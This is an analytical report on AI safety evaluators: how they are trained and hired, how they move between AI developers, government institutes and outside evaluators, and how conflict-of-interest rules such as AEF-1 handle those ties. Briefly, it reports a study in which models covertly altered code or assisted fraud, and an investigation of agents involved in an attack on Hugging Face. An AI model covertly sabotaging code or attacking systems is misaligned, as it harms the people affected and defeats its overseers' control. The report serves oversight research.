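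A new evaluator would probably first work with an unreleased model on the job. Apollo Research's job advert *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) offers successful candidates the chance to run "evaluation campaigns" on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before release, and to build the software for them. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who says he had no academic background, went from MATS to a contract with METR and helped evaluate GPT-4 before its release, and he had to learn how to work on an unreleased model as he did it.

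### Who gets in

MATS has analysed its admissions in unusual detail. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened them and then scored the survivors against set criteria, and about 600 of the highest-scoring went on to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. For the track in experimental research, the score was

0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

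Relevance was 1 for experience directly related to the projects an applicant had chosen, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. If two applicants would each get 8 out of 10 on all three skills, the one with directly related experience scores 8.0 and the one from a distant field scores 6.4. Even with full marks for technical execution and soft skills, the second applicant would score 7.4. The weighting makes sense for a short fellowship, where a beginner may spend half the time catching up, but it also makes it harder for capable people to transfer from other professions unless they find a mentor in their own subject.

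The scoring is not very good at picking out the best researchers. In three earlier cohorts, the information in the applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Results on a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with those ratings. References from AI safety organisations predicted admission better than any other kind of reference. Applicants who already know people in the field therefore seem to have an advantage, though those people may also be the best placed to judge them.

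About twice as many men as women apply to MATS. Its *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people gave their gender when applying for summer 2026. Mentors judged 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women good enough, a difference that could be due to chance. Seven of ARENA's 26 graduates were women. The imbalance in these programmes therefore comes mostly from who applies.

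About half of MATS fellows are international. ARENA's latest 26 participants came from the UK, the EU, the United States, Canada, India and Argentina, and twelve of them held or were working towards doctorates. Their fields included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. At MATS, the share of applicants with doctorates rose from 20% to 28% over four cohorts. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* concludes that the share has been shrinking, but this depends on summer 2026 figures that don't account for a quarter of applicants. All these numbers describe people in training, and comparable data on working evaluators would be more useful.

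### How far the routes overlap

The programmes overlap most clearly in their funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, pays for the International Programme and supports ARENA, to which it made one grant of £817,200, according to its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, calls his organisation "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". GovAI also has money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and smaller donors. Coefficient Giving also mentors fellows at MATS, who get about as much freedom as a newly hired grant-maker, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Its staff are among the mentors on Constellation's strategy and governance fellowship. The developers' own fellowships don't depend on Coefficient Giving, but their fellows learn from employees of a company they might one day evaluate.

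The programmes also share teachers. People from Google DeepMind, the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research have all taught or mentored at MATS, ARENA and the International Programme. Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus and mentor, spoke in two of the five weeks of ARENA's latest course. He says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders got to know each other there.

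A few people connect the programmes. Kidd co-founded and sits on the board of the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office, and advises Pivotal, another fellowship. Former MATS staff relaunched Astra, and at least one now manages Anthropic's external partnerships on AI safety. José Hernández-Orallo, the driving force behind the International Programme, holds a post at Cambridge and sits on the committee of experts that advises the EU's AI Office, according to UPV, his university in Valencia.

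Much of the training takes place in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. In London, LISA houses ARENA and LASR Labs, and people from Apollo and Pivotal work there too. GovAI moved from Oxford to another part of London in April 2025, and it also runs a fellowship in Washington. In the Bay Area, Constellation hosts Astra and offers desks to OpenAI's fellows. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London, and most of its fellows have historically chosen Berkeley, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*. People who can't move have fewer options. The International Programme teaches partly in Valencia, and TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week part-time course for people who can't leave a job or family.

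Location affects what people learn. ARENA's participants rated the value of being at LISA at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they had learned most about the wider field over shared meals. One said a main benefit was "orienting myself to what people seem to think is important". It is harder to establish whether people read the same texts than whether they shared teachers or offices, because published syllabuses list topics more often than texts.

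Nobody has tested whether people who trained together judge models alike. ARENA's participants became more confident that AI safety was the right field for them, from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10 on average, but that is a belief about careers. They may also have agreed on much else before they arrived, since ARENA advertises mainly through AI safety channels and selects people likely to work in the field. Training can also make people more critical of common methods. After the International Programme, Mason-Williams was more inclined to ask whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure, and more aware that different groups care about different risks. To find out whether training affects how evaluators judge models, researchers would have to give the same test results to evaluators with different training and compare their conclusions.

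## How do evaluators move between labs, institutes and auditors?

People from the same few training programmes take jobs at AI developers, government institutes and outside evaluators, and some later move between them. Most evidence about these moves comes from individual cases. Employers like to announce new hires, so it is much easier to find out who joined an organisation than who left and where they went.

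### From developers to evaluators

Beth Barnes founded METR after working at OpenAI. She had also worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning. According to her official METR biography, at OpenAI she helped develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before release. METR now does similar work on OpenAI's models from outside the company. Its president, Chris Painter, had done part-time contract work with Barnes at OpenAI.

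Two more researchers moved from AI labs to METR in 2026. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and announced that he would join METR. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research at about the same time. METR now lists both among its technical staff.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. His example shows that a former employee can be a harsh critic, but people who resign over safety are unlikely to be typical of everyone who changes jobs.

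### In and out of government

Geoffrey Irving and other former employees of AI developers have joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute mentions such arrivals in its job advertisements but has no reason to say where people go when they leave, so the advertisements don't show departures.

*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then chose Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. An Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), says the director was hired and fired within days. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction, which doesn't show that his former employers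 counted against him.

Fall had not come from a developer. He had spent nearly four years at MITRE, a technology research non-profit, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, and had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman then became acting director while continuing to run the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Raman had earlier been dean of engineering at Purdue University, where he researched atomic force microscopy and human biomechanics, according to ANSI (2026), the American standards institute.

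By November the centre still had no permanent head. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News reports that people left but doesn't say where they went.

Moves from the same body to developers are easier to find among its earlier leaders. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute*, from when the centre still had that name, lists Elizabeth Kelly as director and Paul Christiano as head of AI safety. Kelly went to Anthropic in 2025. Christiano, who had earlier founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in 2026. A board seat is not a job at the company, but the connection is fairly close, since a committee of that board receives Transluce's unredacted findings about OpenAI.

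### From evaluators and funders to developers

Daniel M. Ziegler co-authored METR's 2025 paper on the length of tasks that AI models can complete. By October of that year he was working on the developer's side. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names him as one of two internal reviewers of its argument that Anthropic's models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR reviewed the same argument from outside and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on the same day as Anthropic's report. Someone who knows how an outside evaluator thinks can help a company supply better evidence, but could also help it anticipate objections. The published documents don't let readers tell these two effects apart.

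Holden Karnofsky, who wrote Anthropic's report with three others, had co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Joe Carlsmith left the same grant-maker for Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. These moves matter here because funders help determine which evaluators exist, although neither man was an evaluator joining a developer.

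Some evaluators start organisations of their own, as Sydney Von Arx did when she founded Nightingale after working at METR.

People can also cross these boundaries without changing jobs. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed frontier models in simulated work settings and found cases of the models covertly changing code or assisting fraud. The five authors include staff of Anthropic and of the UK AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models. Aengus Lynch worked on the study as an Anthropic fellow but lists another organisation, Theorem, as his affiliation. A count of job changes would not include this working relationship between the developer and the institute.

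### What draws people one way or the other

Salaries at METR are high by most standards. Its advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* lists $286,000 to $503,000 a year. METR (2026) advertised $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer with at least eight years of cloud infrastructure experience. An older METR advertisement listed $180,000 to $420,000 for research engineers.

The pay gap between METR and the developers is mainly in shares. In a 2023 job listing, METR called its pay competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity". Suppose, for illustration, that METR and a developer both offer someone a salary of $400,000, and the developer adds shares worth $400,000 a year. She would earn half as much at METR, or a quarter as much if the shares tripled in value before she received them. Matching salaries may therefore not be enough to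 compete with a fast-growing company.

Shares can also make it easier to leave. An employee who has already sold a large holding may no longer need the higher pay, while a colleague still waiting for most of her shares would give up a lot by leaving. If this effect is strong, a sharp rise in a developer's value would first keep people in place and later let some of them leave for non-profits. Developers could narrow the pay gap with outside evaluators by paying their safety staff less than other researchers. That would make outside evaluation more attractive, but it would also give safety staff a reason to switch to building models.

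Government is in a weaker position, at least in the United States. ABC News puts the American centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $400,000 a person, that would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computing. Donors committed around $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. That is about seven times the centre's annual budget, though some of the money may be for later years.

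Developers attract evaluators with earlier access to models and more computing power, as well as money. METR gets free use of several companies' models, which reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The embedding agreements may reduce it further, since METR's team at Anthropic can now use internal systems without taking jobs there. But months of working side by side also let a company get to know people it might want to hire. The agreements are too recent for anyone to know which effect will be larger.

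The United States limits the number of new H-1B visas, which allow companies to employ skilled foreigners, and normally allocates them by lottery. METR can sponsor staff outside the limit because it is a non-profit, which helps it recruit. But staff hired this way would generally need a place under the limit to move to a commercial developer, which makes it harder for them to leave. Security clearances also limit who can move into some posts at the UK AI Security Institute.

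People may join or leave an AI developer depending on where they think safety work matters most. Benton left Anthropic because he wanted to hold companies accountable from outside, while Carlsmith joined it to influence the model itself. Among people equally worried about AI, those who think developers will make the decisive choices have good reason to work for one, while those who think competition will override the staff's best intentions have good reason to leave.

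The companies may employ many more potential recruits. According to 金融界, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that AI might be advancing faster than humans could control it. If one in a hundred of them joined METR, it would gain 13 people, more than a third of its summer headcount. But signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than resigning, and not all signatories would have the right skills.

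### A map of the connections

On 28 November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman published a map of the ties around the AI Evaluator Forum, after noticing that some names kept recurring on the boards of its twelve member organisations. The map links the members to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Readers can trace each connection to its original source. A simpler version reduces the network to billionaires, companies, charities and evaluators.

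According to Bak-Coleman, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that help create evaluation groups, and staff "move freely" among the companies, charities and groups. He allows for a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

His main example is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of the forum's members. Hedley co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute and was previously OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, a research fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and head of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that funds work on AI. Longview's pooled funds support METR.

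Bak-Coleman's other example is weaker evidence of a revolving door with industry. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. METR and Transluce are both evaluators, so this tie may affect how independent their judgments are of each other, but it doesn't connect either of them to a developer.

Bak-Coleman describes the map as "by no means exhaustive". He was applying for jobs at the time, used AI extensively to help make it, and asked readers to report errors. Readers can check the connections he included because each has a source, but finding the ones he missed is much harder.

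A more serious limitation is that the map has no comparison group. A similar map of cyber security auditors and software companies, or of aircraft inspectors and manufacturers, might look just as crowded. The map also shows that ties exist but not how often people move, which is what the claim that they move freely is about. One varied career can add many lines, and Hedley's alone connects Guidelight to four other organisations.

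Some of the crowding would arise by chance. Suppose, for illustration, that developers offer 80% of the jobs that suit evaluators. If people leaving an evaluation organisation picked their next job at random, 80% of them would go to a developer, and a dense network could form without any favouritism. A researcher would need to find that developers attract a larger share of these people than their share of the jobs to show that they have an unusual pull.

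A small labour market may explain how these connections arose, but that doesn't answer Bak-Coleman's whole argument. He says the structure matters regardless of what individuals intend, because the public has to believe that evaluators are independent. The connections still exist, and a sceptical reader can reasonably ask whether the explanation should reassure her.

### Know-how or influence?

Public argument over these moves intensified in September 2026. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. She mentions Benton's move and Christiano's marriage to one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

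AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that developers' employees are well suited to evaluating models. The companies have an interest in saying so, but there is a good argument for it. Someone who has worked inside a developer knows what its internal records usually contain and which team keeps them, so she can ask for a particular log by name and may notice when the company supplies something less useful.

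The investigation of the Hugging Face attack illustrates why inside knowledge of a lab could matter to evaluators. According to Ottenheimer, METR worked on its first two visits from 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. METR received the full set, more than four times as large, on its third visit. An investigator who knows how a company stores and searches its records can better judge what a selection might leave out. Nobody has established that former insiders on the team made the difference in this case, so it is only an example of the kind of problem they could help with.

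Know-how also passes from outside evaluators to developers. METR tells job applicants that several leading companies followed its example in building their own evaluation teams, and it says that many developers adopted safety policies based on an approach it prototyped. These are METR's own accounts of its influence. If they are right, an evaluator who joins a company may improve tests that the public never sees, on models that no outsider has accessed yet.

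However, confidentiality duties can prevent an evaluator from revealing a former employer's specific secrets, although she can still use her general understanding of how development works. That understanding also becomes outdated. Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, and four years is a long time in this industry. Recent insiders know the most about how a company works now, but they are also the most likely to still have friends, shares and loyalties there.

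An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer might go easy on it, or might try to impress it by finding faults its own staff missed. Economists have studied both possibilities in finance. In AI, researchers can't distinguish between them using only a list of career moves, because it contains nothing about the quality of anyone's work.

The case for evaluators with inside know-how is strongest for tasks that depend on internal evidence, such as investigating an incident or reviewing a monitoring system. It is weaker for tests that outsiders can run on a finished model with public tools. Even where inside knowledge is essential, not every team member needs to have worked for the company being assessed. A former Google employee could bring most of the general understanding needed to assess Anthropic, if the two companies work in similar ways.

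### What a proper study would need

Tracking how evaluators move between organisations first requires a full list of evaluators at each one, with the dates they joined and left. METR's website names more than two dozen technical staff, but a list of current staff omits everyone who has left. Researchers could reconstruct some of these moves from archived web pages, the author lists of papers and public CVs, but they would need the organisations' help to avoid missing staff who never published.

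Researchers studying these moves would also have to decide in advance what counts as one. Painter's part-time contract at OpenAI would count under a broad definition of a former developer employee, but probably not under a narrow one. Fellowships, unpaid advice and board seats raise the same question. Researchers could report each kind of tie separately, so that readers interested only in paid jobs could ignore the rest.

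The most useful basic measure is a yearly rate:

people who left an evaluator for a developer ÷ average number of evaluators employed that year.

This rate is very uncertain for a single organisation because the numbers are small. If two of METR's 35 staff left for developers in one year, the rate would be 5.7%, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from 0.7% to 19%. If 24 of 420 staff across twelve organisations left for developers, the rate would still be 5.7%, but the interval would narrow to roughly 4% to 8%. A study therefore has to cover many organisations or several years, and preferably both.

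Researchers could then compare the rate with those in other technical fields with outside assessors, such as cyber security. They should adjust for the number of employers and the share of suitable jobs that are at the assessed companies, since both affect how many people would move there by chance. Where people go matters as much as how many leave. If ten people left METR, it would matter whether they went to ten different universities or all joined Anthropic.

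A complete record of evaluators' careers would show where they had moved, but not whether moving helps or harms evaluations. To learn that, researchers would have to link career histories to the evaluators' work. They could give the same evidence about a model to evaluators who had worked for its developer, for a rival or for neither. The people scoring the answers would not know who had written them. If former lab employees found more real problems, that would support the idea that lab experience improves evaluations. If they found as many problems as the others but rated them as less serious only when the model came from their old employer, that would be evidence that their past employment influenced their judgment.

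## What conflicts of interest follow, and do current rules catch them?

Evaluators who have worked for a developer, or hope to, have a conflict of interest because that tie could sway their judgement, whether or not it does. Organisations have conflicts too if they need a developer's goodwill or their donors own shares in a developer. The rules on these ties are mostly voluntary, and evaluators wrote most of them. The best known is AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so an organisation that evaluates models also leads the body that issues the standard.

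### How a tie can affect a finding

A tie to a company can bias even an honest evaluator, because so much of the work depends on judgement. Defensible estimates of how fast a company's models are improving can differ widely, as METR's did for Anthropic. An evaluator who owned Anthropic shares might check an unwelcome estimate three times and a welcome one once, then honestly report the estimates that held up. The same person might stop trying to break a safeguard after two unsuccessful weeks, when a colleague without shares would have asked for a third. The incentive is stronger when the shares make up more of the person's wealth, and a spouse's shares create much the same incentive.

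An evaluator in job talks with the company she is assessing is influenced less by money than by the wish to get along with people who may soon be her colleagues. An embedded assessment involves many interviews with those people, and she might soften a criticism or leave an awkward question to somebody else.

Recent employment at the company can also bias an evaluator. A former employee may have helped build the safeguard under review, so criticizing it would mean criticizing her own work. She may also accept the company's reasoning too easily because she used to share it. Someone who resigned over safety might instead read ambiguous evidence too harshly.

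Evaluators may accept a friend's or relative's word on something they would ask a stranger to document. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also said that it shared the Constellation research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants would count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing, and that by this standard METR would probably have to step aside from assessing Anthropic.

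Donors can influence an organisation without contacting it, because its managers know which projects are likely to win the next grant. If the donors' wealth depends on a developer, the managers may avoid work that would embarrass that developer, perhaps without noticing. If a developer owns part of an evaluator, any bias is likely to make the evaluator harsher on the developer's competitors, because the developer gains when they look unsafe. The competitors' secrets could also reach the developer.

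The need for access is the most general of these pressures, because even an evaluator with no shares, friends or former colleagues at a company needs its permission to test its models again. He may save his objections for the most serious problem and let several smaller ones pass. That is a reasonable way to stay on good terms with the company, but readers of his report would not learn about the smaller problems.

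### What AEF-1 requires

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation (the "system provider") have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and section 2.4 requires them to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Section 2.4 also includes more specific questions, such as those about equity stakes and about whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the system provider or a direct competitor.

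The most detailed criticism is Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (3 December 2026), which identifies five gaps in AEF-1. The standard doesn't ask about recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. It requires disclosure of a competitor's stake in an evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one. It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues. It can't address an evaluator's hope of future access, and it allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

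Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation group. Their father, an investor in the company, funds the group through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers the founder a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. Bak-Coleman says no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

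The standard's text supports him on employment. The question contains the word "simultaneously", so a person who resigned from OpenAI yesterday could truthfully answer no. The text also supports him on control, because section 2.2 mentions only the system provider. On family, the passage he criticises concerns direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant, and a sister is normally none of these.

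But the general duty in section 2.4 is much broader than the checklist questions. A pending job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, and so are shares that the evaluator has just given to his sister. An honest evaluator who read the clause carefully would disclose both, so the gap is mainly in the checklist. That gap still matters because busy people tend to answer only the questions on a form, and readers then assume those questions covered everything important.

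Two of Bak-Coleman's examples show how this can happen. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's risk report covering four companies, including OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't list his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the document that accompanied its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated the same model. Neither example suggests that a finding was wrong, but readers who knew about these ties could have taken them into account.

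Scientific journals usually ask authors about past as well as present competing interests. Bak-Coleman cites the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which treats interests as relevant if they arose within 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Applied to METR's risk report of May 2026, that period would reach back to May 2022, before METR existed as a separate organisation. A large part of METR's senior staff might then have something to declare. But the rule requires only disclosure, so following it would take a sentence or two per person, and nobody would have to leave the team.

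Bak-Coleman also complains that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' policy is about one. He counts 39 references, roughly a third of them to the forum's own members, and finds no engagement with the older research on conflicts of interest. The length comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 sets operating conditions for evaluations as well as rules about conflicts. His complaint about the missing research is stronger, because medicine already has workable rules for some of the ties AEF-1 leaves out.

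Governments have not filled these gaps. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on what independence should mean for outside evaluators in the EU, which is still far from a binding definition.

### Evaluators' own policies

Because section 2.3 leaves each organisation to write its own policy, the policies differ. METR describes its position on its public website. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, is designed to meet section 2.3. Apollo Research sets out its rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

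| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by a developer for an evaluation | Takes no money from AI companies | Allowed if disclosed; none so far | Generally asks for the market rate |
| Gifts and grants | Refuses donations from frontier developers' employees | Accepts them, and publishes their share of its revenue | Refuses separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates |
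| Free use of models or computing | Accepts | May accept, with disclosure | — |
| Staff with a financial interest in the developer | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Steps aside if the interest is significant, including through a spouse or dependant | Steps aside |

Evaluators differ most sharply over payment. Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, and says it refuses any job where the pay depends on the result. That rules out the crudest form of influence, but a company that disliked Apollo's findings could still take its next contract elsewhere. METR avoids this problem by relying on donations, but it has to keep its donors happy.

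METR's test for conflicts is the most interesting of the three because it covers ties that nobody thought to list in advance. As Bak-Coleman quotes it, staff should write down every potential conflict in full, along with what each conflicted person contributed, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read it all would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Staff would disclose a friendship, an old consulting contract or a sister's shares. Because the test considers people's roles, an evaluator with shares who only proofread the report would matter less than one who wrote the conclusions.

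The weakness of METR's reasonable-outsider test is that METR has to guess what the outsider would think. People who have spent years around AI companies may consider a shared office ordinary, while an accountant or a member of Congress may not. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. A cheaper option would be to show people outside the field a sample of anonymised conflicts and ask whether these lowered their trust in METR.

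### The evaluator in talks about a job

One of the evaluators in METR's study of the speed of research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, but as Bak-Coleman points out, it answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment. That answer was correct, since talks are not employment. Readers know about the conflict only because METR disclosed more than the question required.

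Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. How much this one matters depends on what the evaluator did. The team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people, so an evaluator who worked full time throughout would have done 40% of the work, and one who worked a day a week would have done 8%. METR could also have asked the evaluator to step aside, but replacing someone on so small a team would have been hard, particularly if the replacement needed the same skills and clearance from Anthropic.

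The redactions make this conflict more serious. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Readers who distrust an evaluator can normally check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence, but for the removed evidence they have to trust METR's interpretation, so it matters more who did the interpreting. METR's table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss helps show where readers have to rely on that trust.

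### A rival's stake in Goodfire

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, when Goodfire raised $50 million. Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman writes that if Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the arrangement. He adds that the public announcements don't establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

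Medical guideline panels have a stricter rule for similar cases. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology count a tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one the guideline covers. A panellist with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects. An equivalent rule might let Goodfire's specialists explain what they found inside an OpenAI model while someone else judged how dangerous the model was.

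The AI Evaluator Forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026), is also stricter than AEF-1. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, and it doesn't limit this to the company under assessment. Read literally, it would exclude an evaluator that Anthropic owned from assessing OpenAI, which section 2.2 of AEF-1 would not. But the letter doesn't say whether a minority stake counts as ownership, which is the question Goodfire raises.

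Goodfire's conflict of interest is probably a bigger risk to OpenAI's secrets than to the public record. Its findings go first to OpenAI's researchers, who can check them and have good reason to reject unfair criticism. OpenAI presumably also knew about the publicly announced investment when it chose Goodfire. The conflict would be much harder to defend if Goodfire were publishing a verdict on whether OpenAI's models were safe enough to release.

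### The investigator and the OpenAI board

Three people carried out an outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes them as two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research. METR published their findings on 26 August. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, according to Curi. On 9 September, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

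The dates support METR's reply that he joined after the investigation had ended, but his appointment was announced only two weeks after publication. Appointments to a board like this usually take longer to arrange, so discussions may have begun during the investigation. An investigator whose spouse was considering such an offer would have had a potential conflict before any appointment. Whether that happened depends on when OpenAI first approached him and what the couple knew at the time.

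It is also unclear which direction any bias from the tie would have taken. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He said his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by behaviour it can verify from outside. He serves on the safety and security committee, which oversees how OpenAI manages risk. Someone in that position could benefit from a frank investigation, but once he has served for a while, a damaging finding may also reflect on his own oversight.

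The tie therefore matters more for future assessments of OpenAI than for this one. If the same investigator took part in METR's current work there, one spouse would be assessing the company while the other helped to oversee it. Transluce's careful policy counts the OpenAI Foundation as part of the developer and requires staff to report potential conflicts. It automatically excludes an evaluator only if the evaluator works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse. Unless a spouse's seat on the foundation's board brought such an interest, Transluce's managers would decide whether to exclude the evaluator. METR's test seems to give a clearer answer, because most outsiders would surely trust an assessment less if they knew that one of its main authors was married to one of the company's overseers.

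### Donors who own shares in developers

Transluce publishes the clearest figures on donors. In 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, and no developer gave it money directly. If these donors stopped giving, Transluce would lose more than a third of its revenue.

Anthropic employees gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI employees did, and Transluce is now assessing OpenAI. A sceptic could suspect it of being harder on OpenAI than it would be on Anthropic, and OpenAI could use the figures to dismiss an unwelcome finding. Transluce's policy partly addresses this by requiring each published evaluation to be accompanied by disclosure of money from the developer's immediate competitors and their employees.

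Transluce's and METR's donation rules both focus on developers' employees. Transluce counts a donor as an employee only if the person worked at the developer when making the gift, and METR refuses donations made by employees or at their direction. A former employee or outside investor with a large shareholding in a developer could give to either organization without falling under those rules, even though the value of the shares would matter to them just as much as to a current employee.

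Gyges describes an indirect route of this kind. The main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges thinks everyone involved probably expected the money to reach METR, but concedes he can't prove it. Even without such an understanding, a grant-maker that funds a programme on AI evaluation can foresee who will apply, because there are so few candidates.

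METR's donors are fairly diverse. They include the Audacious Project, which provided its first institutional-scale funding, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and the UK AI Security Institute. METR also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Having more donors makes METR less dependent on each one, but the list doesn't show how much each gives. If one donor supplied 60% of the money and nine others shared the rest, the first would still have a great deal of influence.

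Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That removes the donor's chance of personal profit, but the charity's budget then depends on the price of the shares. Suppose a charity holds half its assets in Anthropic shares. If Anthropic lost 80% of its value, the charity would lose 40% of its assets, and the evaluators it supports might have to cut staff. Those evaluators would have a financial interest in Anthropic's success even if none of their staff, or the charity's, owned shares.

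### Free computing and the need to return

Free use of models is harder to classify. Gyges argues that METR can't call itself financially independent while it accepts free tokens that could be worth millions of dollars. METR discloses that it uses them.

The OpenAI credits used in the Hugging Face investigation were worth less than 1% of what donors had recently committed to METR, so METR could have paid for them. But OpenAI also supplied extra capacity, which METR couldn't easily have bought elsewhere, and companies control access to their unreleased models. METR therefore depends on developers more for capacity and access than for the money it saves.

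*OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that the investigators warned their reliance on AI could weaken the investigation. They were using OpenAI's models to read evidence of misbehaviour by OpenAI's own agents. A rule against accepting gifts would not have solved this, because a paid subscription would have given them the same models.

Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR as an organisation holds no equity in Anthropic and takes no money from it. But an evaluator that works in a company's offices, on its hardware and with its models depends on it operationally during the assessment. Some of that dependence is unavoidable in embedded work, so it is useful to ask how much an evaluator would lose if the company stopped cooperating.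 METR would lose one important project if Anthropic withdrew, and most of its high-access work if every developer withdrew at once.

Companies also choose their evaluators, which can shape findings without putting pressure on anyone. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* observes that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies have selected. If five of ten honest evaluators are strict and five are lenient, and companies more often invite the lenient ones back, the published findings will become more favourable over time even though no evaluator's standards have changed. A conflict-of-interest form can't detect this, because all ten could complete it truthfully.

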